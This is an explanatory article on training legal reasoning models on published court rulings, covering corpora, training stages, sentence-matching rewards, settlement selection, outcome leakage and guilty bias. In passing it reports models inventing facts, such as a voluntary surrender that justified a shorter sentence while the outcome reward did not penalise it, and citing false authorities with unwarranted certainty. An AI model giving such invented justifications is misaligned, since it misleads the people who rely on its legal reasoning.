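# Training legal reasoning models on published court rulings: what they learn and what can go wrong

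## Court rulings as training data

A ruling is a court's written decision, also called a judgment or, in the United States, an opinion. It usually gives the parties, the facts, the court's reasons and the outcome. Courts in many countries publish their rulings. Chinese courts put almost 11 million online in 2025, according to Zhu's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026). Developers gather rulings into judgment corpora, which are large collections for search, research or training, and train language models on them. Some of these models predict a court's outcome from a description of the case, which researchers call legal judgment prediction. Others draft judgments or answer legal questions. A legal reasoning model is a language model trained or adapted to work in written steps from facts and law to a legal conclusion.

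Court rulings are appealing as training material because they are long and carefully worded, and each one pairs a problem with an official answer. How much a model should learn from that answer depends on how courts produce rulings and how training uses them.

### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. After "The court sentences the defendant to 14", a decent model gives "months" a high probability, "years" a lower one and unrelated words almost none. The model calculates these probabilities from its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

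Training sets the parameters. At each point in a body of text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows. For a text of *T* tokens, the usual measure of error is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The error is small when those probabilities were high. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over a great deal of text.

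The formula doesn't account for whether a witness lied or a sentence was fair, so a model trained on rulings lowers its error by matching what judges wrote, including their mistakes. Developers rarely train a model from scratch. *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* (2024), for example, continued training a general-purpose model on 138,321 Indian cases before teaching it specific tasks. Many prediction systems are simpler and produce only a label, such as "violation" or "no violation", from a description of the facts. Training adjusts their parameters in much the same way.

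### The parts of a ruling

In a hypothetical case from a town of 6,000 people, a court convicts a 34-year-old male nurse of stealing morphine from the hospital and sentences him to 14 months.

A Swiss ruling in the nurse's case would have the four parts that *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) describes. The opening gives the date, the chamber, the judges and the parties, here the prosecution and the nurse. The facts section covers the missing morphine and what connects him to it. In the reasons, the court applies the law to those facts, citing statutes and earlier rulings, and explains the conviction and the 14-month sentence. The outcome is a short list of binding orders.

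American opinions have a looser form. *Understanding Judicial Opinions* (Enriquez, 2014) lists the facts, the applicable law and its application as elements of an opinion, and compares the genre to a scholarly essay or even a short story. An opinion may also come with a dissent, in which a judge who lost the vote argues for a different result, so a model trained on the whole document is trained on both the court's argument and the dissenting one.

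Judges and their clerks write rulings, but not in the order in which the parts appear. Swiss court clerks told Niklaus and colleagues that the facts take about 10% of the drafting time, the reasons 85% and the outcome 5%. In criminal cases the split is 45, 50 and 5. The clerks draft the facts and reasons together, and often word the facts to support the reasons. Higher courts also describe the facts more briefly and generally than lower ones. At the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, court staff draft the facts over the course of the proceedings, as *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) explains.

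This matters because prediction models usually get the facts section as their input. Niklaus and colleagues chose it deliberately. They argue that a model with access to the court's reasons would probably predict better but be much less useful, since the court has done most of its work by the time those reasons are available. The choice is sensible, but the court writes the facts section too, and that section does not exist when the trial begins.

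### Statutes, briefs and headnotes

Other legal documents resemble rulings and are often stored in the same databases. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It defines theft for everyone and doesn't address the nurse's case. The St. Lucie Clerk's *Glossary* defines a brief as one side's written explanation to the court of its view of the facts and the law. The nurse's lawyer would leave out whatever hurts the nurse's case, and is entitled to. A ruling is "a judge's written explanation of the decision of the court", in the words of the Fifth Circuit Library's *Court Terms Glossary*, and it carries the court's authority.

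A headnote is a short summary of a legal point that a publisher's editors print above the ruling. It is not part of the ruling, though it can look official. American rulings are in the public domain, but publishers sometimes claim copyright in their editorial additions, so the non-profit Free Law Project built Blackletter, a machine-learning tool that finds and removes these additions from scanned law books (Palin, 2026, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*).

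### Appeal, precedent and overruling

If the nurse thinks the court got it wrong, he can appeal, which means asking a higher court to review the decision. The higher court may affirm the decision, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Guide for Unrepresented Parties* (2022) defines as meaning that the decision is correct and stands. It may also reverse or change it. A precedent is a past ruling that courts follow, or at least consult, when the same legal question comes up in another case. A later court overrules a ruling by declaring that it no longer states the law. The text of the old ruling stays the same, so a model trained on it can learn that it was overruled only from the later ruling or from a label that somebody added.

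A precedent's weight depends on the legal system. In common-law countries such as the United States and India, the rulings of higher courts bind lower ones, and much of the law exists only in rulings. *NyayaRAG* (2025), a study of predicting Supreme Court of India decisions, therefore gives its models precedents along with facts and statutes. In civil-law countries such as Switzerland and Germany, judges start from a code that the legislature enacted, and past rulings mostly guide judges but don't bind them in the same formal way.

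The contrast is weaker in practice. Swiss judges often cite influential rulings. China also relies mainly on statutes, but its top court issued 20 "guiding cases" in 2025 and added over 5,300 entries to a database of approved cases, according to Zhu. The court says these cases have "reference value for similar cases", in a statement that the China newsletter Pekingnology published in English. A developer who treats every ruling in a corpus as equally authoritative would be wrong in either kind of system.

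### The main judgment corpora

Between 2013 and 2018, the Harvard Law School Library and the startup Ravel Law digitized American case law by taking the bindings off roughly 40,000 volumes and scanning some 40 million pages. The resulting dataset contains over 6.7 million cases, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project*. The agreement with Ravel restricted bulk use until March 2024, when Harvard opened the data to everyone, as the Library Innovation Lab's *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project* (2024) records.

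Despite its size, the collection leaves out most lower-court decisions and covers officially published rulings, according to the Caselaw Access Project's *What data do we have?*. A case that an American nurse did not appeal would probably be missing. People checked the case names, dates and citations, but the text of the rulings is raw output from character-recognition software.

CourtListener, the Free Law Project's search site, has incorporated the Harvard cases and adds new ones with about 200 programs that monitor court websites. It now holds over 10 million opinions, according to the Free Law Project's *CourtListener Research and Awareness Website*. In *Case Law*, the project says it covers more than 99.9% of published American precedent, though this figure is again of little use for understanding ordinary trials. Because the Harvard scans stop in 2018, the project has been scanning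 later volumes itself. Palin reported that it had scanned over 200,000 pages by April 2026 and aimed to reach 2.5 million by the fall.

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) built *Pile of Law* for training. It holds about 256 gigabytes of English-language text from 35 sources, including rulings, contracts, statutes, agency documents and court filings, so a model trained on all of it learns from advocates as well as judges.

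The best-known Chinese corpus is *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018). It started from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the top court's public website. The researchers kept judgments with a single defendant and dropped any charge or law article that appeared fewer than 30 times, which left 2,676,075 cases. Each case became a training pair. For the nurse's case, the input would be the facts section, and the answers would be the law article, the charge and the 14-month sentence. The ten most common charges account for 79% of the cases.

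Acquittals are rare in China. Zhu notes that courts there declared 294 people not guilty in 2025, so a model trained on Chinese criminal rulings has very few examples of an innocent defendant's case. The share of verdicts available for training also varies by year. By a rough calculation in the South China Morning Post, courts posted 75.87% of criminal verdicts online in 2018 and 8.32% in 2022. The total number of rulings posted rose by 13.3% in 2025, but a corpus from the years when courts posted less would still contain a much smaller share of their decisions.

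The Swiss corpus comes from a court of last resort, which hears only disputes that lower courts could not settle. Niklaus and colleagues reduced more than 141,000 decisions to about 85,000 in German, French and Italian by removing cases that had mixed outcomes or ended on formal grounds. More than three quarters of the remaining appeals failed.

Researchers working on Indian rulings long relied on ILDC, a set of 34,816 Supreme Court judgments that run from 1947 to April 2020, according to *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024). *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* introduced a set of 702,945 cases that also covers high courts, tribunals and district courts. It also reports that a clean-up script had damaged ILDC by replacing "co." with "company", which turned "concerned" into "companycerned". Collections for general training can be larger, and *Bringing order into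 the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023) lists one of about 5.4 million Indian cases.

The dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases is small by comparison. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) presents about 11,500 cases and links the facts of each to any Convention articles that the court found the state had violated.

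| Corpus | Size | Years of the rulings | Names of the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caselaw Access Project | over 6.7 million cases | 1658–2018, later extended to 2020 | given |
| CourtListener | over 10 million opinions | from the 17th century on, still growing | given |
| Pile of Law | about 256 GB, only partly rulings | varies by source | varies by source |
| CAIL2018 | 2,676,075 cases | up to 2018 | surname only, in published samples |
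| Swiss-Judgment-Prediction | about 85,000 cases | 2000–2020 | replaced by the court |
| NyayaAnumana | 702,945 cases | up to April 2024 | case titles removed |
| Strasbourg set | about 11,500 cases | 1959–2018 | given, with a second, masked version |

The last column mostly follows national rules on naming parties. Henderson and colleagues found that American, Chinese and Canadian courts name the parties in ordinary civil cases, but German courts do not. Yet the CAIL2018 example that Xiao and colleagues print identifies the defendant only as "Defendant Hu", a surname followed by a placeholder. Some Chinese courts also blanked out judges' names and case numbers until the top court ordered them to stop in January 2026, according to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026).

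Rulings can also contain identifying details after names are shortened or removed. *A Multi-Source Heterogeneous Knowledge Injected Prompt Learning Method for Legal Charge Prediction* (2024) includes a CAIL2018 sample in which a phone thief appears only as Zhou, but the text gives the neighbourhood and street of the theft. The developers of NyayaAnumana removed case titles, case numbers and judges' names, but the parties' names may remain in the body of the ruling. Chalkidis and colleagues were more thorough in the second version of their dataset, using software to replace every name, place and organisation it recognised with a tag such as LOCATION. Most of their models predicted about as well on the masked text, but the strongest lost about two points, which the researchers took as a hint that it had been relying on such details.

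The nurse's ruling would give a model an account of events that the court wrote with its decision in mind, a sentence that may reflect past disparities between defendants, and an age, a job and a small town that could identify him without his name. From many such rulings, a model may also learn what legal citations look like without learning to check them, and so cite false authorities. It may also learn to sound as certain as a judge when it has no grounds for certainty.

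## How a legal reasoning model is trained on rulings

Developers adapt a general-purpose model to legal work in stages. In continued pretraining, the model predicts the words of legal documents, including rulings. In fine-tuning, it learns to answer legal questions, often with the reasons written out. In reinforcement learning, it tries many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Depending on the stage, training can use a ruling's wording, its argument or only its outcome.

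LegalOne, a family of Chinese legal models from February 2026, went through all of these stages. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe building versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models that Alibaba publishes for anyone to download.

### Continued pretraining

Pretraining is the long run of next-token prediction that produces a general model. Continued pretraining, which Li and colleagues call mid-training, resumes that run on text from one field. The measure of error stays the same, but developers often average it over the tokens and report the result as perplexity:

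$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model was about as unsure, at a typical token, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Every token of the nurse's ruling has the same weight in this formula. The "14" in his sentence is one token among thousands, and many of the others belong to stock phrases that appear in every ruling of that court. Much of what the model learns at this stage is therefore vocabulary and form.

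Rulings are the most important kind of text for continued pretraining of legal models, according to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The survey also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general abilities as it trains on legal text. The usual remedy is to mix in ordinary text, and *LegalMidm* (2026) reports that this helped a Korean legal model. Li and colleagues used about 100 billion tokens, 40% from general text and 60% from legal text. The legal text included court judgments, statutes, textbooks, academic papers and legal consultations, mostly from the past five years. They discarded documents with a perplexity above 30 because these were often noise.

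They also controlled the order of the text. To absorb much new material, a model needs a high learning rate, meaning large adjustments to its parameters, but raising the rate can wipe out what it already knows. Li and colleagues' solution was to feed the model familiar text while the rate climbs. They sorted the text into buckets by perplexity and drew from bucket *i* with probability

$$P(B_i \mid t) = \frac{w_i \exp\big(\lambda\, \mathbb{I}_{i=1}(1-\alpha_t)\big)}{\sum_j w_j \exp\big(\lambda\, \mathbb{I}_{j=1}(1-\alpha_t)\big)}$$

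*w* is a bucket's long-run share, α is the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak, λ is 5, and 𝕀 is 1 for the most familiar bucket and 0 for the others. The most familiar bucket has a long-run share of 20%, so it supplies about 97% of the text at the start, when α is near zero.

The smallest model still lost a good deal of its earlier knowledge. It solved 62.6% of a set of school maths problems after fine-tuning alone, but only 49.0% when continued pretraining came first. The 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed. Li and colleagues suspect that the small model didn't have room for both kinds of knowledge.

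It is less clear how much a model gains from pretraining on large numbers of rulings. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of two general models on 300,511 Czech court decisions, then fine-tuned them to analyse how judges argue, which is a different task from deciding cases. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with a measure that penalises both missed labels and false ones.

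Llama 3.1's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 for spotting paragraphs that contain a legal argument and from 77.5 to 76.3 for naming the type of argument. It rose from 75.9 to 78.0 for judging whether a whole decision was formalistic, meaning that it stuck closely to the wording of the law. ModernBERT, a much smaller model, stayed level at spotting arguments, gained four points at naming their type and gained eight at judging formalism, though the formalism test set had only 29 decisions. ModernBERT had also been trained mostly on English before, so it may have learned Czech from the corpus as much as law.

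Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, ran a similar experiment in English with 8.3 million American court opinions. ModernBERT is trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, but the principle is the same. After the extra training, it was one to three points better at tasks such as sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject and finding the passage that a court was about to cite. But it got worse at filling in terms from European human rights law, presumably because the extra training used only American opinions.

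### Fine-tuning on facts and reasons

In fine-tuning, each example has a question and an answer, and only the answer counts towards the error. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained models on recent Chinese criminal judgments in this way. They write the error as

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(Z, Y \mid F)$$

where *F* is the facts, *Z* is a chain of written reasoning, *Y* is the outcome and θ stands for the model's parameters. For the nurse, *F* would be the account of the missing morphine, and *Y* would be the article on theft, the charge and the 14 months.

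The reasoning *Z* is harder to get. A ruling has a section of reasons, but Li and colleagues point out that judges write it after deciding the case, for other professionals, and often skip steps such as working out what the parties disagree about. Both teams therefore had a larger general model, known as a teacher, write the steps, and trained the smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model thus learned the teacher's reconstruction of the reasoning rather than a court's own text.

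Kang and colleagues gave their teacher model both the case and the judgment, and instructed it to explain how one leads to the other in four steps: facts, statute, charge and sentence. A model given the answer may just write a justification for it, and in early experiments the explanations did start from the outcome and work backwards. A stricter prompt made the teacher model reason forwards.

To see whether the difference mattered, the team's legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. In this counterfactual test, the models answered each case before and after the change. The fully trained model changed its answer in the legally expected direction in 83% of cases, compared with 60% for a model that learned from the backward explanations and 43% for the original model, which had no legal training.

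The test shows that the model's answers depend on the facts. Kang and colleagues take the result as evidence that the written steps affect the prediction, which seems too strong, because a model could pass the test without using its written steps. The result is still good evidence that the teacher's prompt affects more than style.

LegalOne gave its teacher more support. Software split each ruling into facts, reasoning and decision, and linked the cited statutes to a legal database. For judgment prediction, the teacher then found the facts, identified the issue, looked up the rules, applied them and reached a conclusion. At each of these five stages, it could use statutes, precedents and working instructions from practising lawyers.

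Next, Li and colleagues had a model rewrite the result to remove phrases such as "according to the reference materials", so that the analysis would read as the writer's own knowledge. They wanted the smaller model to work without reference materials, because users rarely supply any, and they argue that this reduces invented citations. But it also trains the model to state the law from memory as if it had just looked it up. Another model graded the samples for qualities such as logic and consistency, and the team dropped any that scored below 7 out of 10. After they added general material, the final set had 500,000 examples.

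### Rewards and the recorded sentence

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same case, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model doesn't need a written answer to copy. Rulings suit this method because each one records an outcome that a program can compare with the model's answer.

LegalOne's reinforcement learning had five tasks, from easy to hard:

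- reciting a statute, with a reward for overlap with the official wording
- listing the provisions that apply to a set of facts
- answering multiple-choice questions with 16 options, so that guessing rarely pays
- predicting the judgment from the facts
- drafting documents such as indictments and judgments, which a separate model grades against a rubric

In judgment prediction, a general model compares the answer with the court's decision. A predicted prison term earns a reward of 1 if it falls within 10% of the recorded term, and 0 otherwise.

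The effect is easiest to see in the nurse's case with a simpler reward, 1 minus the relative error:

$$R = 1 - \frac{|\hat{S} - S|}{S}$$

where *S* is the recorded sentence and *Ŝ* the predicted one. If the model answers 12 months and the ruling says 14, the reward is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. Kang and colleagues use a steeper version, exp(−3|*Ŝ* − *S*|/*S*), which gives 0.65 for the same answer. LegalOne's rule gives nothing, since 12 is more than 10% below 14.

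| Predicted sentence | 1 minus relative error | JPO | LegalOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 13 months | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 12 months | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 10 months | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0 |

Suppose 14 months was too harsh and a fair court would have given the nurse 10. All three rewards still push the model towards 14, because the recorded sentence counts as correct whether or not it was just, and so does a wrongful conviction.

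LegalOne's 10% margin is meant to allow for judges' discretion, since two reasonable judges might give slightly different sentences. But the margin is centred on the actual judge's sentence, so it doesn't help much if that judge was an outlier.

JPO's full reward has more parts:

$$R = 0.75\,R_{\text{legal}} + 0.0625\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.1875\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The largest part compares the format, articles, charge and sentence with the expected answer. The structure part checks that all four reasoning steps are present and long enough. The consistency part checks whether the articles fit the facts, the charge fits the articles and the sentence fits the charge. A sentence fits if it is typical of past sentences for that charge. If earlier courts gave thieves 10 months on average, an answer of 10 months would score better on this measure than the recorded sentence of 14 months.

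This term made the predictions more accurate. Without it, the score for prison terms fell from 0.536 to 0.497, as one would expect if courts mostly do what they did before. But if past sentences for a charge were too harsh, training rewards the model for the same harshness.

These rewards check the reasoning only loosely. In one example from Kang and colleagues, a man breaks a neighbour's leg by pushing him during an argument. The model shortens his sentence because he surrendered voluntarily, but the facts printed with the case include no surrender. The answer got full marks for the article and the charge, and 0.61 for predicting 10 months when the court gave 12. The printed facts may be incomplete, but if they are not, the model invented a reason for leniency and the outcome reward did not penalise it.

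*LexReward* (2026) uses reward models that grade an answer's style, legal elements (such as the facts and statutes) and chain of reasoning without a reference answer. This puts less pressure on the trained model to reproduce a particular judge's sentence. But the developers then have to rely on the reward models' grades of legal reasoning, which are harder to check than the length of a sentence in months.

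### Learning a ruling and looking it up

A model can also use a ruling without being trained on it. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model can then draw on the text of the nurse's ruling, but its parameters don't change, so the ruling won't be available in the next conversation unless the program retrieves it again.

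If the nurse wins his appeal, a developer can delete the old ruling from the search index or attach a warning to it. A model trained on the ruling can't be corrected so simply, because the ruling's influence is spread over billions of parameters along with that of millions of other documents. Retrieval also lets a user open the source and check it.

*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) describes a model that can look up statutes, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines while it works out a sentence. The model is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards both its final answer and the reasoning that leads to it.

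*LegalEvolver* (2026) presents a similar system that also learns how to search. Its outcome reward adds scores for the articles, the charge and the prison term, and a general model separately grades each search query. The reinforcement learning used only 1,448 cases, chosen because they remained difficult for the model. Recorded outcomes still change the parameters of such a system, so a search tool doesn't remove the problem of the nurse's 14 months.

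### Prediction, legal advice and judicial writing

Developers use the same rulings for three aims: to predict what a court will do, to say what the law requires, and to write like a judge. Their papers often conflate these aims.

Suppose the court misread the theft statute when it convicted the nurse, and most judges in the region misread it the same way. A model built for prediction should predict that the court will convict him and impose about 14 months. A model built for legal advice should identify the conviction as wrong and give him reasons to appeal. A model built for drafting should be able to write a well-formed ruling for either result. No single answer can be right for all three purposes, so a model should be judged by the purpose it was built for.

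Each kind of training favours some of these aims over others. Next-token prediction on whole rulings mostly teaches a model to write like a judge. Rewards for matching the recorded outcome teach it to predict outcomes. LegalOne's exercises on reciting and applying statutes come closest to teaching what the law requires. Kang and colleagues describe part of their reward as measuring "legal accuracy", but it measures agreement with the court. Agreement with the court is probably close to legal accuracy in routine cases, since courts usually apply the law correctly. The two differ when a court gets the law wrong, and a training set doesn't normally mark those cases.

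A model can improve at one of these things and stay bad at another. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the facts of Indian cases, paired with outcomes and explanations. On a test set of 2,389 cases in which law students had marked the facts, the model was 54% accurate at predicting whether an appeal would succeed, compared with 52% for always answering "rejected".

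The model remained almost useless at predicting the court's decisions, but its explanations became somewhat more like the court's. A measure of words shared with the reference texts rose from 0.28 to 0.34, and a measure of similar meaning rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

The training method may partly explain the poor result. The developers used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Koref and colleagues used the same method on Llama, its score for spotting legal arguments fell from 79.5 to 49.7. An older type of model, with all its parameters trained, got about 61% on the Indian cases, which is better but still not impressive, perhaps because the facts alone don't settle many of these appeals.

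### What legal training gains

LegalOne performed much better than general models of its size. Li and colleagues tested it on JEC-QA, a set of questions from China's national legal qualification exam, and on LexEval, a broader collection of legal tasks. They also measured what each stage added to the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Model | JEC-QA | LexEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general-purpose | 44.6 | 60.1 |
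| LegalOne-8B, fine-tuning only | 52.6 | 63.7 |
| with continued pretraining as well | 56.4 | 68.3 |
| with reinforcement learning as well | 62.4 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5, general-purpose | 59.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, general-purpose | 65.3 | 72.8 |

Every stage helped at this size. The smallest model did worse than its general counterpart after fine-tuning alone, and overtook it only with continued pretraining. The results don't show how much the rulings contributed, because every stage also used other material.

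The paper's abstract calls LegalOne's performance state of the art, but the 8-billion-parameter model ranks third on both tests in the paper's own results. That is still remarkable for its size, since Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters. The LexEval results warrant some caution because the Qwen3 model that graded the writing tasks also received the highest writing score.

Specialised models do less well in other comparisons. On a Chinese benchmark in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two older legal models scored 0.37 and 0.45, while the best general model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.75. *LexRubric* (2026) found that leading general models beat most legal ones on open-ended legal tasks. The best legal model in that comparison, LegalOne-8B, scored 65% and beat several general models.

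The age of the base models explains much of this. A legal model inherits the abilities of the general model it is built on, and legal training can't make up for a base that is several years out of date. Li and colleagues excluded earlier legal models from their comparison on the grounds that those models lag far behind.

Specialised models do better when they are new and the test is close to their training. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* also presents a newly trained model, which scored 0.689 on the benchmark's measure of legal knowledge, compared with 0.644 for Gemini. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a model built for labour law averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the best general models and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model. In both cases, the winning model's developers ran the comparison.

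The results for JPO follow the same pattern, with a small winning margin. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.536 for prison terms on Kang and colleagues' own test set. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.512 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.489, both without special training for the task. If every prediction were off by the same percentage, these scores would correspond to errors of about 21%, 22% and 24%. For the nurse's 14-month term, the specialised model would miss by 2.9 months and the general ones by 3.1 and 3.3. Kang and colleagues say the comparison is not direct, and newer general models have come out since.

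The same small model started at 0.114, an error of about 72% by the same calculation, so training on rulings improved it greatly. The strong general models could already do most of what it learned.

The remaining advantages of a small model are mainly practical. Kang and colleagues estimate that their model costs about $0.16 per thousand cases to run, compared with $9.70 for GPT-5.2, excluding the one-time cost of training. A small model can also run on an organisation's own computers. Stammbach and Henderson note that this matters to public defenders because material they send to a commercial model could lose the protection of lawyer-client confidentiality.

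## What a published ruling leaves out

The argument for training a legal model on rulings is that rulings record how courts decide cases, so a model that learns this record learns how to decide cases.

A collection of published rulings omits disputes that ended without one, and it gives the facts as the court stated them after reaching a decision. A model can learn these rulings accurately and still do badly on a case that no court has decided.

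### Cases that never become rulings

If the prosecutor drops the case against the nurse because the hospital's drug records are a mess, no court writes a ruling, so no corpus of rulings contains the case. If he pleads guilty in an American court instead, there is a conviction but usually no reasoned opinion, because the judge has little left to resolve. Guilty pleas produce 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones, according to a 2012 Supreme Court decision cited in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026). The paper adds that cases that end in dismissal or a diversion programme, such as drug treatment, often leave few documents behind. Some courts, including China's, also withhold many of the rulings they write.

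In civil disputes, the main gap is settlement. The parties who settle differ from the ones who go to trial, for reasons that the law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein set out in 1984. In a simple version of their argument, a dispute goes to trial only if

$$(p_c - p_d)\,J > c_c + c_d$$

where *J* is the amount at stake, *p*<sub>c</sub> is the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, *p*<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, and the two *c* terms are what each side would spend on a trial.

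Suppose a worker claims £100,000 from an employer and a trial would cost each side £15,000. If the worker thinks the claim has a 60% chance of succeeding and the employer thinks it has a 50% chance, the worker should accept anything above £45,000 and the employer should pay anything up to £65,000, so they settle. If the worker instead puts the chance at 80% and the employer puts it at 40%, the worker wants at least £65,000 but the employer will pay at most £55,000, so they go to trial.

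When a case is one-sided, both parties can usually tell who would win, so they settle. They are more likely to disagree seriously and go to trial when the case is close. Priest and Klein concluded that claimants should win about half of all trials, however strong or weak claims are in general, if both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly well.

Published rulings leave out disputes that settle, which can badly mislead a model about ordinary disputes. For example, among 1,000 workers with claims, 700 might be clearly in the right, 200 clearly in the wrong, and 100 in a close case. If the clear cases settle and courts split the close ones evenly, workers win 50% of the rulings, but they would have won 75% if all 1,000 had gone to trial. A model trained on the rulings might still recognise a clear case from its facts, but its training data contains few such cases,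 and testing it on other rulings won't reveal the problem.

Real win rates don't follow the 50% rule very closely. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) collected 33,158 claims from decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Claimants won about 45% of the claims that ended in a win or a loss. In the Swiss corpus, however, more than three quarters of appeals failed. Win rates may differ from 50% because one side knows more or has more at stake, such as an insurer that fears a precedent. Selection still affects the results in those situations, but its effect is harder to predict, so a developer can't simply correct for it.

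How much this matters depends on the use. A lawyer preparing for a trial wants to know what happens in contested cases, and rulings are a reasonable sample of those. A worker deciding whether to complain at all also needs to know about the other cases.

### Facts written after the decision

A trial court has to work out what happened and then apply the law to it. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) points out that judges usually settle the facts only when they reach a judgment. When a nurse is tried for stealing drugs, a colleague might testify that she saw him at the drug cabinet, and he might reply that she is mistaken. If the court believes her, the ruling may simply state that he opened the cabinet at 2 a.m. A model that starts from this sentence can learn how theft law applies to a man who opened the cabinet, but not how to decide whether he opened it.

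The wording of a ruling can also reveal the result. Outcome leakage occurs when a model's input contains information that exists only because the case has been decided. "The claim fails" is an obvious example. "The claimant failed to show" is less direct but nearly as useful to a model, and so is a choice of facts that makes one side look unreasonable. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on such cues instead of the merits of the case.

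Leakage has been common in published research. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) discusses a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, who found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. In many of the others, the model's input was text from the judgment that included the verdict. Accuracy was much lower in the few papers that made real predictions.

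Watson and colleagues wanted to know how much leakage matters when the verdict is removed. For each claim, the prediction models received a label, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts in about 80 words. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the outcome. The prediction models had to choose between a win, a loss and other outcomes, such as an order for more evidence. Law experts labelled the 1,128 test claims by reading the full judgments, and marked about a quarter of them as containing some hint of the result.

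Most of the trained models did better on the claims with hints. To see why, the researchers took a simple model that uses only three-word phrases and had a language model search its 5,000 phrases for leakage. The language model flagged 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The researchers then trained and tested the simple model with and without these phrases.

| What the model could use | Score |
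|---|---|
| all phrases | 62.27 |
| only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| all phrases in training, flagged ones hidden in the test | 60.85 |
| flagged phrases hidden in training and test | 61.62 |

The scores are macro-F1, not the percentage of correct answers. For each outcome, F1 combines precision (the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct) with recall (the share of cases with that outcome that are correctly predicted). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three outcomes, giving each equal weight. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 using the same summaries.

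A model given only 200 suspicious phrases beat two specialists. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a prediction system outperforms lawyers. But a model trained and tested with those phrases hidden scored less than a point lower than with them visible. Watson and colleagues conclude that the text still contains useful legal information without the shortcuts.

They may be right, but the experiment can't establish it because the list of phrases is unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate who checked 30 phrases agreed on 73% of them, and the language model agreed with the professor on only 53%. One of the influential flagged phrases is "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages, so a worker would write it on the claim form before any hearing. Real leakage also probably remains in the other 4,800 phrases and in the choice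 of facts, since every summary came from a finished judgment.

### Guilty bias

Criminal rulings also contain very few innocent defendants. In a corpus of 1,000 cases with 990 convictions and 10 acquittals, a program that always predicts "guilty" has an accuracy of 99%. Its false guilty rate, the share of innocent cases that it predicts as guilty, is 100%. A better program might correctly identify 8 of the 10 innocent defendants and wrongly label 15 guilty ones as innocent. It would be right in 983 cases, so its accuracy would be 98.3%, lower than the first program's.

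Training has the same weakness. Suppose a model gives "guilty" a probability of 0.99 in every case. Its average error, by the usual measure, is

$$-(0.99 \ln 0.99 + 0.01 \ln 0.01) \approx 0.056$$

compared with 0.693 for a model that gives 0.5 every time. It has eliminated 92% of the error without using the facts, and even a perfect ability to recognise innocence could remove only the rest.

The existing Chinese datasets for judgment prediction come from public cases that all ended in guilty verdicts, according to *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Models trained on them predict a charge for every defendant. DISC-Law, a Chinese legal model, predicted a crime even when the facts described self-defence or a defendant too young to be criminally responsible.

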